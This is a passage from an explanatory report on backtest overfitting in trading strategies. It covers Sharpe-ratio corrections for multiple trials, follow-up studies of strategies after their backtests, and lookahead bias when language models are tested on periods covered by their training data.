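The error is larger for strategies that earn small, steady gains and occasionally lose a lot. López de Prado (2017), in *The Sharp Razor*, allows for this with the probabilistic Sharpe ratio, the probability that the true ratio is above a benchmark S*:

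PSR = Φ( (S − S*) × √(T − 1) ÷ √(1 − g × S + (k − 1) ÷ 4 × S²) )

S is the measured Sharpe ratio per period and T is the number of periods. The skewness g is negative when large losses are more common than large gains. The kurtosis k measures how common extreme returns are, and is 3 for a bell curve. Φ converts a number of standard errors into a probability.

López de Prado applies the formula to a fund with 24 monthly returns and an annual Sharpe ratio of 1.59. If the fund's returns followed a bell curve, the probability that its true Sharpe ratio was above zero would be 98.2 per cent. With the fund's actual skewness of −2.4 and kurtosis of 10.2, the probability is 91.3 per cent. A third year with the same statistics would raise the probability to 95.3 per cent.

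Calm and turbulent periods also change the error. In *Signal-to-Noise Ratio Inference under Volatility Clustering and Heavy Tails*, López de Prado, Porcu and colleagues (2026) derived a formula for the error when the volatility of returns clusters.

### The expected best of N worthless trials

Suppose a researcher tests N worthless rules, independent of one another, on one year of data. Each measured Sharpe ratio is a random draw from a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the researcher reports the largest. Its expected value is approximately

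E(N) = (1 − γ) × z(1 − 1/N) + γ × z(1 − 1/(N × e))

Here z(p) is the value that a draw falls below with probability p, e is 2.718, and γ is the Euler–Mascheroni constant, 0.5772.

The formula comes from extreme-value theory. The largest of many draws from a bell curve approximately follows a Gumbel distribution, whose mean is its location plus γ times its scale. The location is z(1 − 1/N), the level that, on average, one of the N draws exceeds. The scale is the distance from the location to z(1 − 1/(N × e)). For N = 10, the two z values are 1.28 and 1.79, so E(10) = 0.423 × 1.28 + 0.577 × 1.79 = 1.57. The exact value is 1.54, and the approximation improves as N grows.

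E(N) is always below √(2 ln N). For any positive t, the average of e^(t × largest draw) is at most the sum of the averages of e^(t × draw) over all N draws, which is N × e^(t²/2). It is also at least e^(t × E(N)), because the exponential curve bends upwards. So E(N) ≤ ln N ÷ t + t ÷ 2. The right-hand side is smallest when t = √(2 ln N), where it equals √(2 ln N).

With y years of data, the standard error is 1 ÷ √y instead of 1, so the expected best Sharpe ratio is E(N) ÷ √y.

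| Independent worthless trials | Expected best, 1 year | Upper bound, 1 year | Expected best, 4 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.57 | 2.15 | 0.79 |
| 45 | 2.24 | 2.76 | 1.12 |
| 100 | 2.53 | 3.03 | 1.27 |
| 1,000 | 3.26 | 3.72 | 1.63 |
| 8,800 | 3.83 | 4.26 | 1.91 |

A simple strategy can produce many trials. Bailey and colleagues point out that seven on/off settings make 128 combinations, the best of which is expected to show a Sharpe ratio above 2.6 over one year. Reporting the best of 30 training runs of a neural network benefits from luck in the same way.

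### The minimum backtest length

Setting the expected best equal to a Sharpe ratio S and solving for the number of years gives the minimum backtest length:

y = (E(N) ÷ S)², which is less than 2 ln N ÷ S²

For 45 independent trials and S = 1, this is 2.24², or five years. For 8,800 independent trials it is 14.7 years.

Bailey and colleagues write that anyone who tries more than 45 independent configurations on five years of data is "almost guaranteed" to find a worthless strategy with a Sharpe ratio of 1. This claim is too strong, because their formula gives only the average of the best ratio across searches. With 45 trials, the best ratio reaches 1 in about 44 per cent of searches, and with 200 trials in about 92 per cent. For the same reason, a backtest of the minimum length can still mislead, and the paper calls that length necessary but not sufficient.

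### Related rules find less

If the 8,800 rules had been independent, the best would have had an expected Sharpe ratio of about 1.9 over four years, compared with 1.27 in the experiment. But many of the rules were nearly the same. If two rules buy on the 11th business day, and one holds for four days and the other for five, they share four days of returns each month, so their profits have a correlation of √(4/5), or 0.89. Two rules that differ only in their stop loss have identical profits if prices never reach either level.

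About 100 independent trials would give an expected best ratio of 1.27 over four years. This estimate of the effective number of trials is rough because the best ratio varies between random price series. Any number from 30 to 400 would also be consistent with the result.

### Consulting a hold-out set repeatedly

A hold-out set, test data that researchers keep aside until the end, protects against a lucky search result only if they use it once. If a strategy fails on it and they go back to try another, the hold-out set becomes part of the search.

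Suppose the hold-out set covers two years and the researcher accepts any strategy with a Sharpe ratio of at least 1 there. The standard error is 0.71, so a worthless strategy passes 7.9 per cent of the time. If the researcher tests 20 independent worthless strategies, the probability that at least one passes is 81 per cent. A reader who sees only the strategy that passed cannot tell that the others were tested.

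Bailey, Borwein and colleagues (2014), in *The Probability of Backtest Overfitting*, list further weaknesses of hold-out testing. Researchers usually know how markets behaved in the hold-out period, and this knowledge can influence how they design a strategy. Short tests are also unreliable, and the paper cites advice against using a hold-out set when there are fewer than 1,000 observations in total, or about 20 years of data for a strategy that trades weekly.

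Researchers can avoid the problem of prior knowledge by testing a strategy on data that do not exist yet. The 2014 paper on random prices praises Leinweber and Sisk for presenting a strategy at a conference and announcing that they would publish its results on new data six months later.

### When the chosen rule loses money

If returns are independent over time, a worthless rule has an expected future profit of zero before costs, however good its backtest was. Bailey and colleagues simulated many random walks, split each in half and chose the one with the highest Sharpe ratio in the first half. The chosen walk's Sharpe ratio averaged about 1.7 in the first half and about 0 in the second.

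The chosen rule will tend to lose money if past gains make future losses more likely, which the researchers call a compensation effect. They first created this effect artificially by shifting every simulated series so that its average return over the whole period was zero. A series that gained 6 per cent in the first half then had to lose 6 per cent in the second, so the series that did best in-sample did worst out-of-sample.

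Their second example is more realistic. A strategy's cumulative profit m returns gradually towards a long-run level of zero:

m(t) = 0.995 × m(t − 1) + random shock

On average, half of any deviation from the long-run level disappears after ln 2 ÷ (−ln 0.995) ≈ 138 observations. The strategy with the best backtest usually ends it far above that level, then loses an average of 92 per cent of the excess over the next 500 observations. Bubbles or too many investors using the same strategy could cause this reversion.

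The paper's warning that good backtests are often followed by losses therefore depends on such reversals. If gains tended to be followed by more gains, the selected strategy would keep doing well for a while. A single loss after a good backtest is weak evidence of a reversal. *Backtest overfitting in financial markets* (Bailey, Borwein and colleagues, 2016) describes a public program that repeats the search for monthly rules, with an example in which the best rule had a Sharpe ratio of 1.59 in-sample and −0.18 out-of-sample. The prices were random, so the loss was bad luck and well within the sampling error.

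### The probability of backtest overfitting

*The Probability of Backtest Overfitting* defines this probability as the chance that the trial with the best in-sample result ranks below the median of all trials out-of-sample. The method for estimating it, combinatorially symmetric cross-validation, needs only the daily profits of every trial:

1. Put the profits in a table with one row for each day and one column for each trial.
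2. Cut the rows into an even number of equal blocks, in date order.
3. Use half of the blocks as in-sample data and the rest as out-of-sample data. Repeat this for every possible choice of blocks. Four blocks give 6 splits and 16 blocks give 12,870 (the paper misprints this as 12,780).
4. In each split, find the trial with the highest Sharpe ratio in-sample. Rank it among all N trials out-of-sample, from 1 for the worst to N for the best.
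5. Divide the rank by N + 1 to get w, and calculate the logit, ln(w ÷ (1 − w)). It is negative when the trial ranks below the median.
6. The probability of backtest overfitting is the share of splits with a negative logit.

This invented example has four rules and four blocks, and the table gives each rule's profit in per cent. All the rules are equally volatile, so the one with the highest profit also has the highest Sharpe ratio.

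| Rule | Block A | Block B | Block C | Block D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 2 | −4 | −1 |
| 2 | 1 | 0 | 3 | 2 |
| 3 | −2 | 3 | 1 | −3 |
| 4 | 0 | −5 | 2 | 4 |

The next table goes through the six splits.

| In-sample blocks | Best rule in-sample | Out-of-sample blocks | Its rank there | Logit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B | 1 | C, D | 1 | −1.39 |
| A, C | 2 | B, D | 4 | 1.39 |
| A, D | 1 | B, C | 2 | −0.41 |
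| B, C | 3 | A, D | 1 | −1.39 |
| B, D | 2 | A, C | 4 | 1.39 |
| C, D | 4 | A, B | 1 | −1.39 |

Four of the six logits are negative, so the estimated probability of backtest overfitting is 67 per cent. This estimate applies to the practice of choosing the in-sample winner, not to any particular rule. Rule 2 did not lose money in any block and had the highest total profit.

For the 8,800 rules on random prices, the estimated probability of overfitting was 55 per cent, close to the 50 per cent expected if the in-sample winner were no better than a rule picked at random. Bailey and colleagues then created a second price series with a real effect by raising the average return in the first five days of each month by a quarter of a standard deviation. For this series, the estimated probability of overfitting was 13 per cent. The best rule's Sharpe ratio was 1.54, compared with 1.27 on the random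 prices. The difference is about half a standard error, too small to tell which effect was real.

The paper also suggests rejecting a strategy when the probability is above 5 per cent, which would mean rejecting the search that found the real effect.

In simulations, the estimates differed from the theoretical values by 2.1 percentage points on average and by 9.9 at most. Nearly all the errors were overestimates. The researchers had adjusted every worthless series to have a Sharpe ratio of exactly zero over the whole period, so gains in one part of the period had to be offset by losses in another. The simulations therefore do not show how accurate the method is when returns are independent.

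The probability can be high when all the strategies are equally good, because the in-sample winner is then no better than the others. A researcher can lower it by adding obviously bad trials, which the winner will beat. The method cannot detect wrong trading costs or look-ahead bias. Bailey and colleagues warn against using this measure to choose strategies, since that would also be overfitting.

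### The deflated Sharpe ratio

Several corrections adjust the significance test for the number of trials. As Yin and colleagues describe them, White's Reality Check (2000) uses resampled data to test whether the best of all the strategies examined is really superior. Hansen's Superior Predictive Ability test (2005) modifies that procedure to better detect real skill.

*Backtesting*, an article by Campbell Harvey and Yan Liu, converts a Sharpe ratio into a t-ratio and requires a higher t-ratio as the number of tests grows. The best rule on random prices has a t-ratio of 1.27 × √4 = 2.54 and a p-value of 0.011. The simplest correction multiplies the p-value by the number of trials, so five trials are enough to raise it above 0.05.

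Bailey and López de Prado (2014), in *The Deflated Sharpe Ratio*, proposed a correction that also allows for skewed and extreme returns. Despite its name, the deflated Sharpe ratio is a probability. It is the probabilistic Sharpe ratio with the expected best of N worthless trials as the benchmark:

S* = √V × E(N)

V is the variance of the Sharpe ratios across the trials. A value of 0.95 or more usually counts as a pass.

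The blog post *Deflated Sharpe Ratio* (2018) uses a strategy with an annual Sharpe ratio of 2.5 over 1,250 trading days, chosen from 100 trials. The variance of the annual ratios across trials is 0.5, the skewness is −3 and the kurtosis is 10. The calculation has three steps, with 250 trading days in a year:

1. The benchmark is √0.5 × 2.53 = 1.79 a year. Dividing by √250 gives daily values of 0.113 for the benchmark and 0.158 for the strategy.
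2. The correction for skewness and kurtosis is √(1 + 3 × 0.158 + 9 ÷ 4 × 0.158²) = 1.24.
3. The strategy is (0.158 − 0.113) × √1,249 ÷ 1.24 = 1.28 standard errors above the benchmark, which corresponds to a probability of 0.90.

The strategy therefore fails at the 0.95 level. If it had been the best of 46 trials, it would just have passed.

The deflated Sharpe ratio of the best rule on random prices depends on how many independent trials the 8,800 rules represent. If returns follow a bell curve, the ratio is about 0.50 with 100 independent trials and about 0.10 with 8,800, and the rule fails the test in both cases.

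### The unknown number of trials

The expected best ratio, the minimum backtest length and the deflated Sharpe ratio all require the number of trials, which papers and investment proposals almost never report. Bailey and colleagues compare hiding this number to an old fraud in which a swindler sends 10,240 people a forecast for the next month, telling half that the market will rise and half that it will fall. Each month the swindler drops everyone who received the wrong forecast and splits the rest in half again. After ten months, ten people have seen ten correct forecasts in a row and know nothing about the other 10,230.

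Some recent studies record every trial automatically. *What survives honest evaluation?* (2026), which studies trading strategies that language models devise, takes N and V from a ledger of every strategy the search tested. *Thinking Fast, Trading Late* (2026) counts 545 trials, including some that measured something other than a Sharpe ratio. With only 139 test days, its benchmark is a Sharpe ratio of 0.26 a day, or about 4.1 a year. Hardly any real strategy could reach that, so failing the test is weak evidence that a strategy lacks skill.

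Counting every trial as independent makes the correction too strict when trials are related. A researcher can instead group trials with similar returns and count the groups, but the result depends on how similar two trials must be to share a group.

### Real effects that fail the test

The deflated Sharpe ratio is strict even when the number of trials is correct. Suppose a researcher runs 100 independent worthless trials over four years. To pass at 0.95, the best trial needs a Sharpe ratio of about 1.27 + 1.645 × 0.5 = 2.09. The chance that any of the 100 reaches this is about 0.15 per cent, far below the 5 per cent that "0.95" suggests, because the test compares the true ratio with the expected best of the worthless trials instead of with zero.

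A Sharpe ratio threshold of 1.64 would let through 5 per cent of such searches. A strategy with a true Sharpe ratio of 1, about twice the market's, would exceed 1.64 in 10 per cent of four-year backtests, but would exceed 2.09 in only 1.5 per cent.

Real differences between trials also make the test stricter. In the blog post's example, the variance between trials is 0.5, but sampling error over five years would produce only about 0.2. If the trials are independent, the rest would come from some strategies being truly better than others. The formula treats all the variation as luck, which raises the benchmark from 1.13 to 1.79.

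Zheng (2026), in *On the Boundary of Admission Gates*, measured the downside of strict tests by planting known effects in simulated data. Each run had 40 candidate strategies, five of them with a real effect, and 322 days of training data. Zheng compared picking the candidate with the best training result to picking only from those that passed four tests, including a deflated Sharpe ratio of at least 0.95. The table gives results from 400 runs at each effect strength.

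| Average t-statistic of the real effects | False choices without tests | Runs in which a strategy passed the tests | False choices among those that passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.72 | 59 per cent | 1.7 per cent | 40 per cent |
| 1.44 | 24 per cent | 4.7 per cent | 0 per cent |
| 2.87 | 1 per cent | 60 per cent | 0 per cent |

When effects were weak, the tests prevented most mistakes but also rejected nearly every strategy. When effects were strong, they prevented few mistakes, because choosing the best candidate without them was already right 99 per cent of the time. The tests did not cut false choices to zero for the weakest effects in the table, although Zheng writes that they do so when effects are weak. The 40 per cent in that row is very uncertain because it is based on only about seven accepted strategies.

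The tests also failed completely when Zheng applied them to total returns instead of returns above the market's. The market's daily volatility was 2.1 per cent, compared with 0.7 per cent for the part of returns specific to each strategy, so market movements hid the real effects. The deflated Sharpe ratio rejected every real effect, even those with a t-statistic of 4.

Combining several tests does not guarantee a useful result either. *Equity Strategy Backtesting* (2026) merges several of them into a single grade, the MinervaScore. Zheng reports that in a real-market test, the score's rank correlation with later results was 0.013, which is indistinguishable from zero.

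### Estimating the true Sharpe ratio of the best trial

A reader who wants to compare two strategies needs an estimate of each one's true Sharpe ratio, and a pass or fail does not provide that. Pav (2026), in *Post-Selection Estimation of Sharpe Ratios*, compared nine estimators in simulations. One subtracts the expected best of N worthless trials from the reported ratio. Another, the James–Stein estimator, moves the best ratio towards the average of all the trials:

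estimate = average + s × (best − average)

s = 1 − (N − 2) × (1 ÷ y) ÷ (sum of squared differences between each trial's ratio and the average)

If the trials vary no more than sampling error would cause, s is close to zero and the estimate is close to the average. If they vary much more, s is close to 1 and the estimate stays close to the best ratio.

Suppose 100 trials over four years have an average annual ratio of 0 and a standard deviation of 0.7, and the best has a ratio of 1.8. The sum of squared differences is 100 × 0.49 = 49, so s = 1 − 98 × 0.25 ÷ 49 = 0.5, and the estimate for the best trial is 0.5 × 1.8 = 0.9. Subtracting the expected best ratio instead gives 1.8 − 1.27 = 0.53.

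Pav also simulated many searches that differed in the number of trials, the length of the data and the spread of true skill. He measured how well each estimator ranked the winners of these searches by true Sharpe ratio. The table gives Kendall's tau between each estimator's ranking and the true one.

| Estimator | Independent trials | Trials with correlations of 0.75 to 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| James–Stein | 0.57 | 0.22 |
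| Expected best subtracted | 0.45 | 0.31 |
| Reported ratio, no correction | 0.15 | 0.32 |

Uncorrected ratios are almost useless for deciding which of two teams found the better strategy when trials are independent. If the trials are highly correlated, luck affects them all in much the same way, so choosing the best adds little bias and the uncorrected ratio does as well as any estimator Pav tried.

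Pav recommends the James–Stein estimator for general use, but not the estimator that subtracts the expected best. He considers the results inconclusive because he tested only a few kinds of search, and he also assumed normally distributed returns.

The developers of the deflated Sharpe ratio report better results for their own methods. In *How to Use the Sharpe Ratio* (September 2025), López de Prado, Lipton and Zoonekynd found in simulations that the corrected methods did better than ordinary t-tests and common corrections for multiple testing. These results do not contradict Pav's, because their simulations concern whether a strategy has skill, while his concern how much skill it has.

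## Strategies followed after their backtests ended

Corrections for selection depend on knowing how many trials a researcher ran. Testing a strategy on data from after its backtest is a more direct check. Two studies did this for hundreds of strategies. One found almost no relation between backtested and later Sharpe ratios, and the other found that Sharpe ratios fell by a median of 73 per cent after the backtest. Both teams linked their results to backtest overfitting, but sampling error, changing markets and imitation by other investors can produce similar figures.

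### 888 algorithms on Quantopian

Quantopian was a website where members of the public wrote trading algorithms and tested them on past share prices. The company invested in some of the algorithms. *All that Glitters Is Not Gold* (Wiecki, Campbell and colleagues, 2016) compared the backtests of 888 algorithms with their performance over at least six months of later data. All four researchers worked for Quantopian.

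Each backtest began in 2010 and ended when the user deployed the algorithm, between January and June 2015. The later data ran to February 2016. The R-squared between the backtest Sharpe ratio and the later one was below 0.025, which means a correlation below 0.16.

Measures of risk predicted their own later values much better than Sharpe ratios did. LeCompte's *In-sample vs. Out-of-sample Performance of 888 Trading Strategies* gives an R-squared of 0.67 for annual volatility and 0.34 for maximum drawdown, the largest fall from a peak. This is partly because volatility is easier to measure. Half a year of daily returns gives a strategy's volatility to within about 6 per cent, but its annual Sharpe ratio only to within about 1.4, more than most strategies' true ratio.

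Wiecki and colleagues also found that the more a user backtested an algorithm, the further its later results fell short of its backtests. Sampling error alone would not cause this pattern, so it is the study's best evidence of overfitting. The measure of backtesting was rough because users copied code from one algorithm to the next. On Quantopian's forum, one user reported 13 backtests for a contest entry but 562 in total, some of them for unrelated sketches.

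Some users certainly overfitted. The winner of Quantopian's first contest wrote on the same forum that they had chosen the algorithm's stocks by searching the web for the best performers of the backtest period. The algorithm did very well in the one-month contest, but its performance then collapsed.

### The R-squared to expect without overfitting

Suppose nobody overfitted, and the true annual Sharpe ratios of the algorithms vary with a standard deviation of 0.5. The sampling error of a measured ratio again has a standard deviation of 1 ÷ √(years of data). The expected R-squared then follows in four steps:

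1. The true ratios have a variance of 0.5² = 0.25.
2. A five-year backtest adds an error variance of 1 ÷ 5 = 0.2, so the backtested ratios have a variance of 0.45.
3. Half a year of later data adds an error variance of 1 ÷ 0.5 = 2, so the later ratios have a variance of 2.25.
4. The two errors are independent, so the covariance of the two measured ratios is just the variance of the true ones, 0.25. The correlation is 0.25 ÷ √(0.45 × 2.25) = 0.25, and the R-squared is about 0.06.

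The table repeats the calculation for other cases. The last column assumes a backtest so long that it has no sampling error.

| Length of later data | True spread 0.3, five-year backtest | True spread 0.5, five-year backtest | True spread 0.5, perfect backtest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half a year | 0.01 | 0.06 | 0.11 |
| 1 year | 0.03 | 0.11 | 0.20 |
| 3 years | 0.07 | 0.24 | 0.43 |
| 5 years | 0.10 | 0.31 | 0.56 |

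With a true spread of 0.37 and no overfitting, the expected R-squared is 0.025. The Quantopian figure is weak evidence of overfitting because nobody knows the true spread. The evidence would be stronger if the spread were known to be 0.5, since the expected correlation would then be 0.25. With 888 independent algorithms, a correlation has a standard error of about 0.03, so a result below 0.16 would be clearly lower than expected.

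Trading contests on another platform, Quantiacs, suggest that the assumed amount of noise is realistic. Guecioueur (2023), in *Machine Traders, Human Behavior, and Model (Mis)Specification*, found that the middle half of entrants' later Sharpe ratios spanned at least 2 units in most of 12 contests. The assumptions above imply a span of 2.0 over half a year, but the comparison is rough because the contests may have been shorter or longer.

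One result suggests that the true Sharpe ratios had a larger spread. Wiecki and colleagues trained machine-learning models on many features of the backtests, and the models predicted the later Sharpe ratios of held-out algorithms with an R-squared of 0.17. With half a year of later data, even a perfect forecast of the true ratios could reach 0.17 only if their spread was at least 0.64. With that spread, the backtest Sharpe ratio alone should have predicted the later ratios with an R-squared of about 0.11. This is more than four times the maximum reported for it, so something other than noise must have weakened its predictive power.

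That could be overfitting or a change in the market. US share prices fell sharply in August 2015 and January 2016, after years of gains, so algorithms that had just held shares would have gone from good results to bad ones. A model that recognised such algorithms could predict the later period well without identifying lasting skill. The 0.17 may also be partly luck because, as LeCompte notes, the researchers tried several techniques on the same data.

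LeCompte also reports that the last year of the backtest predicted the later Sharpe ratio better than the whole backtest did. If each algorithm's true ratio were constant, the longer record would predict better because it has less sampling error. The result therefore suggests that the true ratios changed over time.

### Strategies sold by investment banks

Investment banks sell "alternative beta" strategies, which follow fixed rules to earn returns from known effects such as momentum. Antti Suhonen, Matthias Lennkh and Fabrice Perez compared the backtests of 215 of these strategies with their live results after launch. The backtests averaged 10.7 years and the live records 4.6 years, according to Alpha Architect's *Quantifying Backtest Overfitting in Alternative Beta Strategies* (2018).

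LeCompte reports in *Live Performance of Alternative Beta Products* that the median Sharpe ratio of 215 strategies was 1.20 in backtests and 0.31 live. Only 18 of the strategies did at least as well live as in their backtest, and 65 had a negative live Sharpe ratio. The fall was at least 50 per cent in every asset class, and it was over 30 percentage points larger for the most complex strategies than for the simplest.

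Sampling error weakens the correlation between backtests and later results, but it does not by itself lower the average. A Sharpe ratio measured over 4.6 years of live trading has a standard error of 0.47, which makes some ratios too high and others too low. Across 215 strategies these errors should largely cancel, so the fall in the average needs another explanation.

The Sharpe ratios may have fallen because the banks chose the strategies with the luckiest backtests. If a bank tested independent rules over 10.7 years, each with a true Sharpe ratio of 0.31, it would need about 300 of them for the best to show an expected ratio of 1.20. A computer search can easily test that many, and complex strategies have more settings to search, which fits their larger fall. If many of the rules were related, as in the search on random prices, the bank would need to test more of them, so luck in selection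 may explain only part of the fall.

### A larger sample with a shorter window

In *Evaluating Structured Strategy Backtests*, Liu (2026) followed 1,726 strategies that ten banks and asset managers had launched since 2009. Liu rescaled all returns to a volatility of 10 per cent a year, so a return of 4 per cent means a Sharpe ratio of 0.4. The average return fell from 4.1 per cent in the year before launch to 1.0 per cent in the year after. These figures are not comparable with the fall from 1.20 to 0.31, which covers whole backtests and uses medians.

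A strategy that had earned one percentage point more than another before launch earned only about 0.14 points more afterwards. Noise could account for this without any overfitting. A Sharpe ratio measured over one year has a standard error of 1, so if strategies' true Sharpe ratios have a standard deviation of 0.4, the expected share of an earlier difference that persists is 0.16 ÷ (0.16 + 1), or 0.14.

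Liu resampled blocks of each strategy's returns to estimate how much of the fall in returns after launch came from noise. In the real data, each extra point of return before launch was associated with a fall 0.80 points larger. Noise alone produced 0.70 to 0.74 points in the resampled data, about nine-tenths of the effect. The rest was small but statistically significant.

Liu's main explanation is that firms launch strategies after a good spell for that type of strategy, and the good spell then ends. On average, returns rose by about 0.8 points for strategies launched after the weakest spells for their type and fell by about 4 points for those launched after the strongest. This pattern is partly automatic, because a good spell raises a strategy's own pre-launch return, which then has further to fall.

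The regressions support the timing explanation less well than Liu suggests. When Liu measured live returns relative to similar strategies, the figure fell from 0.14 to 0.03. But Liu did not rescale the relative returns to 10 per cent volatility, so the two figures are in different units. Liu also reports a positive coefficient of 0.72 between the strength of the spell before launch and the later change relative to similar strategies, and takes this to mean that stronger spells were followed by larger falls. But Liu defines the change as live minus backtest, so a positive coefficient means that stronger spells were followed by smaller falls.

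### Signals that other investors copy

A real effect can also shrink because investors learn about it and trade on it. McLean and Pontiff (2017), in *Does Academic Research Destroy Stock Return Predictability?*, tried to separate this cause from overfitting. They collected 97 signals that academic papers had reported as predicting which shares would outperform others. For each signal, they simulated buying the fifth of shares with the highest predicted returns and betting against the fifth with the lowest.

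"Does Academic Research Destroy Stock Return Predictability?" (McLean and Pontiff, 2016) compares the returns of strategies based on published predictors over three periods. In the months covered by the original papers, the average return was 0.58 per cent a month. Compared with that figure, the average return was 26 per cent lower between the end of the original data and publication, a gap of 56 months on average, and 58 per cent lower after publication.

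McLean and Pontiff treat 26 per cent as the most that overfitting and similar biases could explain, because some investors may have seen the papers before publication. They attribute the other 32 percentage points to trading by investors who had learned of the signals. To support this, they show that trading in the relevant shares rose after publication, and that returns fell more for signals that were cheap to trade on.

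Other researchers found less evidence of copying. Falck, Rej and Thesmar (2021), in *Why and how systematic strategies decay*, rebuilt 72 published signals and found that the Sharpe ratio fell by 43 per cent on average after publication. The year of publication explained 30 per cent of the differences between signals, with larger falls for newer ones. Researchers may have searched harder for signals in recent years, or investors may have copied them faster.

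Signs of overfitting, such as a complicated formula or a result that depended on a few observations, explained another 15 per cent. Measures of how easily investors could trade on a signal added almost nothing.

*Does Peer-Reviewed Research Help Predict Stock Returns?* (Chen, Lopez-Lira and Zimmermann, 2022) compared published signals with ratios mined from company accounts. From 29,000 ratios, it kept those with a t-statistic above 2 in the same periods as the published signals. After those periods, the published signals kept 53 per cent of their original return and the mined ratios 51 per cent. If investors copying signals from journals caused most of the decline, the mined ratios should have kept more of their return. But many of them resemble published signals, so investors who traded on the published versions may have weakened both.

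The bank strategies use many of the same effects as the published signals, so some of their 73 per cent fall probably reflects the same decline. But their fall is considerably larger than the 43 per cent that Falck and colleagues found, and extra tuning by the banks may explain part of the difference.

### Costs and missing strategies

Trading costs explain little of the fall in two of these studies. Wiecki and colleagues charged estimated costs in both periods. Liu's returns exclude costs in both, so costs would make an investor's real results worse than Liu's figures but did not cause the fall.

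Missing strategies could bias the results in either direction. Mathematical Investor's *Backtest overfitting in smart beta investments* (2017) says that Suhonen, Lennkh and Perez selected their 215 strategies from a database of about 3,000, keeping those with enough data. If banks withdrew failing strategies early, this selection would have excluded some of them, and the true fall would be larger than 73 per cent.

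Omitting strategies that never reached the market biases the comparison the other way. If firms reject candidates that backtest poorly, the launched strategies have unusually lucky backtests, so including the rejected candidates would probably show a smaller fall. Liu, however, calls the measured fall a lower bound because the unlaunched strategies are missing.

### AI trading methods in 2026

The most recent test separates the effect of a new period from the effect of real trading. In *Can AI Make Money in Crypto?*, Yu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested 32 AI trading methods on ten cryptocurrencies. They trained the methods on data from 2021 to 2023, chose the settings on data from 2024 and ran the final backtest on data from 2025. Of the 24 machine-learning methods that forecast returns, 23 made a profit in that backtest, while Bitcoin lost 7.6 per cent.

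From 4 June to 21 September 2026, Yu and colleagues tested eight of the better machine-learning methods by paper trading (trading on an exchange with simulated money). They also ran an ordinary backtest of these methods over the same weeks. The table gives total returns in per cent.

| Method | Backtest, 2025 | Backtest, June–September 2026 | Paper trading, June–September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
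| Graph attention network (GATs) | 71.7 | −15.9 | −8.8 |
| Convolutional network (TCN) | 62.9 | −35.2 | −33.2 |
| Gradient-boosted trees (XGBoost) | 41.9 | 34.0 | 27.5 |
| DoubleEnsemble | 37.5 | −19.0 | −10.8 |
| TabNet | 34.5 | −54.4 | −50.8 |
| LSTM | 32.9 | 24.1 | 34.1 |
| Simple network (MLP) | 30.3 | −45.6 | −46.8 |
| Temporal routing adaptor (TRA) | 25.1 | −3.8 | −3.0 |
| Holding Bitcoin | −7.6 | 30.4 | 30.4 |

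Six of the eight methods lost money in paper trading, and the same six lost money in the backtest of those weeks. The losses therefore came much more from the new period than from the way the exchange filled orders. For all 14 methods that were paper traded, returns differed from the backtest of the same weeks by an average of 6.25 percentage points, and paper trading gave the higher return for ten.

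Selection explains part of the reversal. Yu and colleagues chose the eight methods based on their 2025 results, so those results are in-sample. The eight had a median return of 36.0 per cent in 2025, compared with about 21 per cent for all 24 methods. If the difference was pure luck, about 21 per cent would have been a fairer expectation for a similar year. The eight methods' median return in paper trading was −9.8 per cent, so selection alone cannot account for the losses.

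A change in the market is a likely cause of the rest. Bitcoin fell in 2025 and rose by 30 per cent in the later period. Unlike the eight, six methods that used language models or learned to trade by trial and error improved, from a median return of −29.9 per cent in 2025 to 13.2 per cent in paper trading.

A Sharpe ratio measured over only three and a half months has a standard error of about 1.8, so most of the differences between methods could be due to chance. TabNet's ratio of −8.3 is too low for chance alone to explain.

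Yu and colleagues then traded four methods with real money from 24 August to 21 September 2026. Only a strategy run by the language model Qwen made a profit, gaining 3.7 per cent while Bitcoin rose 11.6 per cent. An annualised Sharpe ratio estimated from four weeks of returns has a standard error of about 3.5, so this test cannot show which method is best.

In the live test, the gap between the price a method intended to pay and the price it got was about six times as large as in paper trading. Qwen's live return was 6.4 points lower than its paper-trading return over the same weeks, while the other three methods' returns differed by 4 points or less. A language model can give different answers to the same question, so Qwen may simply have made different trades in the two accounts.

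## Language models tested on years they have already read about

Researchers who train a network on past prices can make sure that its training data end before the test begins. They usually cannot do this with a large language model, because its developer has already trained it on a large amount of text, which may include news reports of how share prices moved in 2021.

A language model's training cutoff is the date after which its training text contains little or nothing. For earlier dates, the model may reproduce an outcome from that text instead of forecasting it. The test is then partly in-sample, even if the researcher did not train the model. *AI Agent Observability in Finance* (2026), a survey of trading programs built on language models, describes a model that processed companies' 2019 earnings calls and listed COVID-19 as a risk.

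### A headline test rerun on the training years

In *Can ChatGPT Forecast Stock Price Movements?*, Lopez-Lira and Tang (2023) asked ChatGPT whether each news headline was good, bad or neutral for the company's share price. The answers predicted the next day's return. The headlines were published after the model's training cutoff, so it could not have read about the outcomes.

Gao, Jiang and Yan (2025), in *Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts*, reran the test on years before the cutoff to measure how much recall adds. They used Meta's Llama-3.3-70B, which has a stated cutoff of December 2023, and 91,357 Bloomberg headlines from 2012 to 2023 about 1,587 US companies. They scored each answer as +1 for good, 0 for neutral and −1 for bad.

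For each headline, the researchers also asked the model whether the company's share price rose or fell on the next trading day, giving it only the company's name, its ticker and that day's date. The allowed answers were "up", "down" and "unknown". A language model gives every possible next word a probability, and the researchers added the probabilities of "up" and "down". This sum, called the lookahead propensity or L, is near 1 when the model gives a direction and near 0 when it answers "unknown". Because the question contains no news, a correct answer can come only from the training text or from luck.

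Kodak shows how strong the recall can be. On 28 July 2020 the company announced a government loan to make drug ingredients, and its shares rose by as much as 318 per cent the next day. Given only the company's name, its ticker and the date, the model assigned a probability of 0.9999 to "up".

L was at least 0.95 for about 23 per cent of the company-days before the cutoff and close to 0 for 42 per cent. In 2024, after the cutoff, it was below 0.0001 for all 7,806 questions. The recalled direction predicted the actual return (t-statistic 3.5), but only in the half of the sample with higher L.

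Gao and colleagues then estimated this regression:

next-day return = company effect + date effect + a × S + b × L + c × S × L + error

S is the headline score. The company and date effects remove each company's average return and each day's market-wide move. If the model only interprets the headline, S should predict returns equally well whatever the value of L, and c should be zero. A positive c means S predicts returns better on days whose outcome the model seems to recall.

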